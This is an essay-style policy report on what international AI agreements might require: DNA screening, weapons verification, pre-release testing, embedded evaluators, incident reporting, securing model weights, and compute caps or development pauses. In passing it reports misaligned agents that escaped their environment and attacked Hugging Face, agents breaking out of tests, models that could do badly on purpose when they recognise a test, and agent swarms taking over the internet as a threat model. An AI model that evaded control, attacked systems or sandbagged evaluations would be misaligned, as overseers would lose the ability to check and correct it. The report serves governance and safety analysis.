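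Other countries might follow without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This would be another Brussels effect, with the United States setting the rule, though it would not affect suppliers without American customers.

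A treaty could set a minimum screening standard for everyone, though complete coverage is a long way off. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to make it hard for buyers to tell which suppliers might let an order through. If that worked, a terrorist would still need only one lax supplier, but searching for it would risk a report to the police.

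### A promise the Soviet Union broke

The first two duties depend on governments telling the truth, and the history of the Biological Weapons Convention is not encouraging. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, yet it violated the treaty by running a huge secret weapons programme, much of it through an organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

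According to Anthropic, Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. The others might have sincerely told an inspector that they were not making weapons. Scientists developing a vaccine or a detector may have to grow the pathogen and study how it spreads, as weapon makers do. AI would add work that needs no fermenters or animals, which would leave inspectors even less to see. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons.

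States tried for years to agree on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected a draft in 2001. In September 2025, Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the speech as mainly a political opening, because American governments had resisted binding verification for decades. Fluegel does not expect AI to solve the technical problem, and notes that some experts increasingly think true verification is impossible. By December 2025, the US government had taken no further action.

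NTI welcomed the proposal but wants AI to be part of a broader strategy. It recommends better use of the reports members exchange each year, international assessments of how well each country complies, a stronger secretariat and regular reviews of new science. These measures are more modest than inspections and would probably not have exposed Biopreparat. But they could help an honest government show that its laboratories are harmless, which would give its rivals less reason to start weapons programmes.

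Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes how the software could compare countries' annual reports with their budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers, and point human analysts to anything odd, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used this kind of clue in 1942, when he guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from their journals.

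But the software can use only the data it gets. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that 113 members submitted a report in the latest count and that 74 kept theirs confidential. That leaves 39 public reports, from about a fifth of the membership. A system trained on those would have the most data on the most open countries and might flag them most often. Governments would also want to know who ran it, and China would hardly trust an American company's model to judge its laboratories.

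Lewis, who does not discuss Trump's proposal, is the most sceptical about new agreements. Equipment for brewing beer can also grow a biological weapon, and he recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work there. He considers an international agreement on AI premature. It could be a general political promise, which would need the support of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, or a set of precise limits, like the payload and range limits that some states apply to missile exports. He thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to write limits that would last.

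The third duty is easier to test than Lewis's argument suggests. Outsiders can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests. They can place harmless test orders with DNA suppliers, as the United States already plans to do under its new policy. They can also read another country's laws and see whether its courts apply them. These checks would not reveal a secret military laboratory, but they would show whether a government was making its companies keep the most useful part of the promise.

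### A draft clause and its loopholes

In plain language, the promise might read:

1. No member will use AI to design, make or obtain a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, even if the work never leaves a computer.
2. No member will use AI, or provide an AI model, to help any group get one of these weapons or a nuclear weapon, or to help another state do so. The five recognised nuclear states may continue work on their own nuclear weapons and assist one another.
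3. Each member will require its AI developers by law to prevent their models from giving substantial help with these weapons. Developers will check who uses advanced biological abilities, and will not publish the weights of a model that could give such help once someone removed its safeguards.
4. Each member will require all sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, to screen their customers and orders.
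5. Members may carry out research to treat disease and to protect people against these weapons.

The fifth paragraph is necessary for medicine, but it is also the largest loophole. A modern Biopreparat could describe all its work as protection. Members could narrow the loophole by declaring their defensive projects and letting foreign scientists visit them, but a government would not declare a project it wanted to hide.

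"Substantial help" also needs a baseline. Gupta and colleagues compare a model with public tools such as a search engine, while Reflection compares its model with one that people can already use. The second method makes sense for a company deciding on a single release, but in a treaty it would let the limit rise with every new model. Suppose each release may help a novice 10% more than the best model already available. After ten releases, the permitted help would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original level, even if every developer obeyed the rule. A treaty should therefore fix the baseline, for example at what people could do with a search engine in a given year.

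Paragraph 3 covers companies but not a government's own models. Only the promises in the first two paragraphs would restrain those, and these promises can't be verified. The DNA rule would miss second-hand machines and sellers in countries that had not joined. The clause does not cover drone swarms or cyberattacks, and its nuclear exception lets the five states use AI to make their own arsenals more dangerous. It also comes too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If later research shows that one of these models can give substantial help, governments will have to rely on DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines.

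## What testing, reporting and security duties would they have to accept?

A government cannot keep its companies' models from helping with weapons unless somebody finds out what those models can do. States would therefore also have to accept routine duties to test powerful models by a common standard, tell other states about serious incidents, guard model weights and share some safety research. Each duty would make a state reveal something it now keeps secret, or give outsiders some say over when its companies may release a product.

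### Testing before release

Most proposals call for testing models for the same dangers, mainly misalignment and the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. To measure a dangerous ability, testers usually use a version of the model without its filters, give it hard tasks and compare the results with a preset threshold. To measure alignment, they check whether an agent cheats, hides what it is doing or leaves its test environment when given the chance.

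The tests would have to start well before a model goes on sale, because an unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. States would have to require tests before a company uses a new model, even on its own computers.

Government institutes are best placed to test AI models for weapons risks. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI points out that the US government has classified intelligence, expertise in defence against these weapons and secure computers that no company can replicate. Governments have shared test results before. In 2024 Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced in 2025 that developers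 could test a model once and share the results with a network of institutes from ten nations, which did not include China.

Under a treaty, each state could test its own companies' models and accept the others' results, if they all used the same methods. The states would probably keep many of the test questions secret, because a good question about nerve agents reveals what its writer knows, and a developer who has seen it can train a model to answer it. The results are sensitive too, because a rival can learn from a model's high score on hacking what the state's spies may soon be able to do.

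The treaty would also have to settle what follows a bad result. A company might have to add safeguards and repeat the test, or offer the model only to users it has checked. *International Agreements on AI Safety* goes further and would let a network of national safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But it also acknowledges that a small change in a prompt can greatly alter a result, and that Britain's institute does not think its tests can certify a model as safe. A model that fails hard biology questions is probably little use to a terrorist, but answering them correctly doesn't show that it would help in a laboratory. If governments have to prove danger, they will seldom stop a release. Some of the paper's proposals would make developers prove safety instead, but nobody yet knows how to do that completely.

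Rare misbehaviour is especially hard to rule out. If an agent breaks out of its environment once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), yet a million customer tasks would produce about a hundred breakouts. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need roughly 30,000 tasks without a breakout, and the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way when it recognised a test.

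Neither government is eager for a common standard. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). China suspects that common rules would be American rules. Alberto (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*) quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China would be more likely to accept a standard that its own scientists had helped write.

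### Evaluators inside the companies

A test of a finished model reveals little about how the company trained it or whether managers ignored warnings from staff. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, an idea borrowed from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

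CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

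OpenAI made agreements with four groups in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised.

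Critics object that the companies choose their own examiners and sometimes pay them. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should examine a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic has conceded part of this. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report. As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind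 AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

The objection about money does not apply to METR, which takes none from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR has also criticized Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report at its invitation and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But Anthropic still chose METR and could choose somebody else next time. Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

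A treaty could require governments to choose and pay the evaluators, as they do with bank supervisors. That would answer domestic critics but do little to build trust between rival countries. The US government would be unlikely to believe a Chinese inspector's report that a Chinese laboratory was safe, and neither country would willingly give the other's inspectors the access an employee has. Anthropic already withholds its model architecture from METR, so it would certainly not show it to a Chinese official.

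### Reporting serious incidents

States have previously accepted a duty to report accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

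The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then keep supplying the information those countries need to protect their people. Reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, but it requires little information that a government would want to hide after radiation has been released.

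An AI convention would need its own definition of an incident, and a definition based on injury would miss the most useful warnings. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian portal hurt nobody, but other governments would want to know about them. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from lawmakers behind three state AI laws, called such behaviour a "warning shot". A treaty could borrow the nuclear convention's wording on releases that are "likely to occur" and cover any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, escapes its developer's control or is stolen.

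Existing deadlines for reporting incidents vary. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach and ten after a death. The agents attacked Hugging Face for six days, so a report on day 15 would have come too late to help anyone stop them. A short warning within a day would help others respond, and a fuller account weeks later could explain what went wrong. The warning could state which systems the agents were attacking and how to block them, even if nobody yet knew the cause.

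The first warning of an AI incident should go directly to the states at risk, because they have to act on it. A central office could keep more detailed reports and look for patterns, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for reactors, but no such office exists for AI. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but other victims of an attack would have to learn of it some other way.

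Governments have more reason to keep quiet about AI incidents than about reactor accidents. Sweden could detect Chernobyl's radiation with its own instruments, but a company whose computers have been attacked may not know that an AI did it, or whose AI it was. A report may also reveal an unreleased model's abilities or an unrepaired software flaw. States would probably insist on exempting military systems from reporting, as they did with nuclear weapons, and on describing unrepaired flaws only to those who could fix them.

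These states may already have some duty to warn each other. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Under that rule, a government that knew AI agents in one of its data centres were attacking foreign hospitals would have trouble justifying its silence. But the rule depends on what the government knows, so a government that never requires its companies to report can plead ignorance. A treaty could remove that excuse by requiring every member to pass a domestic reporting law.

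### Guarding the weights, or giving them away

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabyte per second could copy it in 17 minutes. If the machines holding the weights could send out only 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take nearly four months, giving the company time to notice. Other precautions include giving fewer employees access and encrypting the weights.

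*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), sets out five levels of security. The first keeps out amateurs, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. They think companies would need government help and years of work to reach the fifth. A treaty could assign each model a level based on its test results. Auditors checking compliance would learn exactly where a laboratory's security was weak, so each state would want to use its own auditors.

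Protecting model weights from theft is in principle the easiest duty to accept, since every owner of a secret model already wants to keep it secret. A promise not to steal other people's models would be much harder. American and Chinese intelligence agencies are probably the most likely to steal weights from each other's countries, and neither government will give up spying. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against theft as part of keeping China behind, so Beijing could reasonably see little benefit for China in accepting this duty.

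Security rules also have no effect on a model whose developer releases the weights publicly, as many of China's leading developers do. These developers gain customers and influence by letting anyone run and adapt their models, so a rule on open weights would hurt China more than the United States. If Washington proposed the rule, China would suspect that its real purpose was to protect sales of American closed models.

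A complete ban on publishing model weights would be hard to justify. Hugging Face's defenders needed a Chinese open-weight model when the closed ones refused to help them, and many poorer countries could not afford to build anything comparable. The American government also encouraged open-weight models in its action plan of July 2025. A narrower rule would require developers to test a model as a hostile user would run it, with its safeguards removed, and to publish the weights only if the results stayed below agreed thresholds. If a model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, its weights might have to stay unpublished. For hacking, a delay could be enough to let defenders repair their software first. A six-month delay would do Chinese developers little harm while their open-weight models trail the leading models by about that much, but it would hurt them much more if they caught up.

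### Sharing safety research

In the early 1990s China asked the United States for help with the electronic locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Good locks on China's warheads would have made both countries safer. The Clinton administration refused because it feared the information would reveal too much about how American weapons were designed.

AI safety research raises the same worry more often, because a state that shares it may help its rival catch up. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Tools for seeing what happens inside a model may expose a dangerous plan, but they may also show engineers how to improve the next version. Tests for dangerous biological capabilities can also show what is worth learning.

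Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare fields of research by whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. They find relatively low risk in two fields: methods of verifying what others do with AI, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling an incident. Neither does much to make a model more capable, and both are of little use if only one country has them.

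Much safety research is neither clearly safe to share nor clearly too dangerous. Scientists could probably exchange methods for monitoring agents at work and, after fixing the flaws involved, examples of how agents escaped from test environments. They would have to be more careful with training methods, even ones that improve alignment. A treaty could oblige states to share anything that helps others contain a dangerous model and leave the rest to their discretion. Governments would sometimes abuse that discretion, but if all safety research had to be shared, laboratories would stop classifying their best work as safety research.

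### What domestic law already supplies

The EU has the most complete set of binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP presents systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source models that present systemic risk are not exempt from these duties.

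China already requires companies to pass checks before release, though mostly for risks other than dangerous capabilities. Under its Interim Measures of 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The accompanying standard requires a model to answer at least 90% of sampled questions acceptably and to refuse at least 95% of questions it should not answer. It mainly covers political content, discrimination and privacy. A government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance. China would thus have little trouble adding tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing checks, and the main concession would be showing the results to foreigners.

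The United States has no comparable federal law. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI), six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

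| | Testing | Incident reports | Security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding for models with systemic risk | Binding, to the Commission | Binding |
| China | Binding for public services, mainly about content | Binding for cybersecurity incidents, within hours if serious | General cybersecurity law only |
| United States, federal | Voluntary, under the Accord | Not among the Accord's four layers | Not among the Accord's four layers |
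| California | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Binding, to the state | Developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights |

None of these rules requires a government to inform a foreign rival. But they would make a treaty easier to accept, because a state that already collects test results and incident reports would only have to agree to share some of them. The United States would have to pass the most new legislation. Amodei asked in November for a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, so at least one large developer says it would welcome the domestic requirements.

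### Turning them into international duties

Two days before the Security Council meeting in September, 22 leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an initiative of President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World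 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would be much stricter. Above a set amount of training compute, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management, because even a harmless model is a risk if the laboratory is badly guarded. After the audit, the network of institutes could halt the work. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let foreign officials stop one of their companies. They might accept a version in which each country's own institute held that power and had to explain its decisions to the others.

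More than 200 people signed the September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The campaign gives examples, such as bans on AI control over nuclear launches and on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but CoinGeek notes that it endorses none in particular. That made it easier to sign but leaves negotiators the harder task of choosing the red lines. The deadline is weeks away, and governments have not reached an agreement. Red lines would also depend on the duties described here, because a state cannot tell that a model is near a line without testing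 it.

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from the heads of AI companies make work on international law urgent. Governments could choose between several legal forms. A full treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but a later president can usually abandon it as easily. States could also start with a framework convention that sets out general aims and add precise duties in later protocols, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The Security Council could act fastest by adopting a binding resolution like Resolution 1540, but the United States and China could each veto it, and, like 1540, it might leave governments to judge their own compliance.

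## Would they have to limit how far and how fast AI is developed?

Even if a state tested every model, reported every accident and guarded all model weights, its companies could still build more powerful AI as fast as possible. Some researchers therefore want states to restrain development itself, through a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, a cap on the computation used in training, or a halt that might last for decades. Trump has refused to slow down at all, while Amodei, who proposed the speed limit, rejects a halt.

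### Why testing might come too late

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out that nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model is already on a company's computers, where thieves may copy it or its agents may break out, as OpenAI's did. Governments would then have to supervise how people use it, which is more intrusive than preventing its training.

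Amodei worries more about pace. In September he wrote that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. AI is also speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of its research to its models, though no model can yet design its successor alone. The typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If development accelerates while safety work takes as long as before, each new model will get less scrutiny.

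Others doubt the danger or think a halt would make things worse. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic gave few specifics when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI could do a great deal of good, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

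The need for limits depends largely on whether dangerous abilities appear gradually or suddenly. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, tests of one can reveal dangers to expect in the next, and duties to test and report may be enough. If abilities can jump, or if models improve one another within weeks, states need a limit in place before anyone has seen the danger.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

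A worldwide speed limit comes just below a full pause on Amodei's ladder. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour.

In November Amodei suggested that American law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Shirin Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

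Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. If self-improvement took six generations of models to reach a critical level, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait and could make fewer, larger jumps to wait less often.

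A treaty would also have to define when a waiting period begins. A company that keeps training the same model may never declare it finished, and a model that only tidies up software may still speed up research. Amodei offers the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure how fast an AI system improves itself. A waiting period partly answers this objection because days are easy to count, but a rival would still have to find out when training ended and what the model did afterward.

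The United States would give up more at first, because its companies have the best models to use for research. If they alone waited 60 to 90 days per generation, a seven-month lead could disappear after about three generations. If Chinese companies waited too, the lead might survive, and China would question why it should accept a rule that kept it behind.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Investors seem to have expected little harm from a modest slowdown. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose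 about 9% on the day Amodei published the plan and postponed training the company's next frontier model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial".

### A cap on training compute

A compute cap would not require a definition of self-improvement, because it limits something engineers can measure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty with two thresholds. Members would prohibit both civilian and military AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Members would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute went into them.

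The treaty would require members to review the thresholds at least once a year. Members would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development, which would make it far harder to impose now than in 2023. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. Companies would have to switch them all off, and governments could hardly recover the open-weight ones that people have already downloaded.

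### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in July 2026, after circulating it the previous November. They keep the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but let people continue using existing models. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows which step would lead to it, so they also restrict much of the work that might come before it.

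Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training runs above 10²³ FLOP on older models. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data and use only approved techniques. It could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each member would gather every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared, monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards and could limit yearly production.

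Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would help spread training over many unmonitored sites. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Officials would prohibit some of this work and supervise the rest, and members could not fund, teach or publish anything prohibited. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific uses could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

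An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that handles daily business. MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of fifteen states that makes most decisions by majority vote. The United States and China would probably not accept that arrangement, because other countries could outvote them.

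Under the 2025 draft, the United States would lose its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and its companies could no longer sell better general-purpose models each year. China would give up trying to overtake the United States. The ban on chip research would hurt China more, because Huawei would have to stop improving its chips while they were still well behind Nvidia's. In return, China could probably buy better chips, since the draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. Each country would have to let the other's inspectors see code that its companies now keep secret.

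Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would lose customers, because their companies could rarely sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. Most other countries would have to give up on building their own frontier models, and would have no vote on the council. These countries' participation matters because, Scher and colleagues estimate, a halt by the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

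Scher and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to this soon. In 2025 they judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence, so they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration and secure channels between officials. They believe the full agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it immediately, but warn that later advances could weaken it.

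Scher and colleagues' plan for a halt would leave existing models running because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But Anthropic's models now do a growing share of the company's research. A halt adopted today would probably also have to restrict what existing models may work on, which Scher and colleagues concede would take more invasive controls.

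### How a cap wears out

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed cap gradually stops working. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold. If a dangerous ability takes *C* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. This is how long a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold back an ability that takes 10²⁶ today:

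| Yearly fall in the compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Years until it fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 11.4 |

The last row uses an invented rate to show what a ban on research could achieve. If the ban slowed progress that much, the cap would last more than four times as long as at the sixfold rate. Without a research ban, a cap might speed up the search for better methods, because they would be the only legal way to build a better model. But it could also slow that search, because researchers often test their ideas in large training runs, which the cap would forbid.

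Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven all at once. Another invention like that could shorten the time a compute cap stays effective by one or two years before officials noticed.

A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would not stop the ability in the table. An ability that takes ten times that much compute today would fit under the cap after about 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Negotiators would also have trouble deciding where to set a cap, because companies publish so little that outsiders can confidently estimate training compute for only some models, as Scher and colleagues note. A cap based on estimates that were too high might not restrain anyone.

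### Lower caps, or caps on abilities

Members could lower the cap as methods improve, as Miotti expected them to. To keep up with a sixfold yearly improvement, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. Sixteen H100s could complete a run at the three-year cap in three or four days. Officials would soon have to watch universities and small companies, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is largely why they want to restrict research instead.

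A cap on tested abilities would not become outdated in this way, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous however little compute it took to train. Amodei wants a law that could block a model's training or use if its abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but they settled for limiting compute because developers know in advance how much they plan to use.

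States could combine the two, using the size of a planned run to decide whether it needs permission and tests during training to decide whether it can continue. Testers would have a good chance of catching abilities that grew gradually, but they might miss those that emerged only later, when someone found a better way to prompt the model or connected it to other tools. They might also be fooled by a model that recognised the test and did badly on purpose. The United States and China would still have to agree on the tests.

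### What restraint would cost

A long halt could lead to many deaths by delaying cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If new AI would save ten million lives a year, a halt that delayed this by ten years would lead to 100 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points to save more lives than were lost through the delay. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% risk unacceptable, could easily accept a halt on those terms. Someone who put the risk at 1% could not, unless they also counted future generations, but they might still accept a speed limit, which would delay the benefits by perhaps a year.

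The extra time helps only if safety research advances in the meantime. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and could study them for years under Scher and colleagues' proposed halt. They would learn less about how more capable models behave, but MIRI thinks building those models to find out is a gamble that should be avoided.

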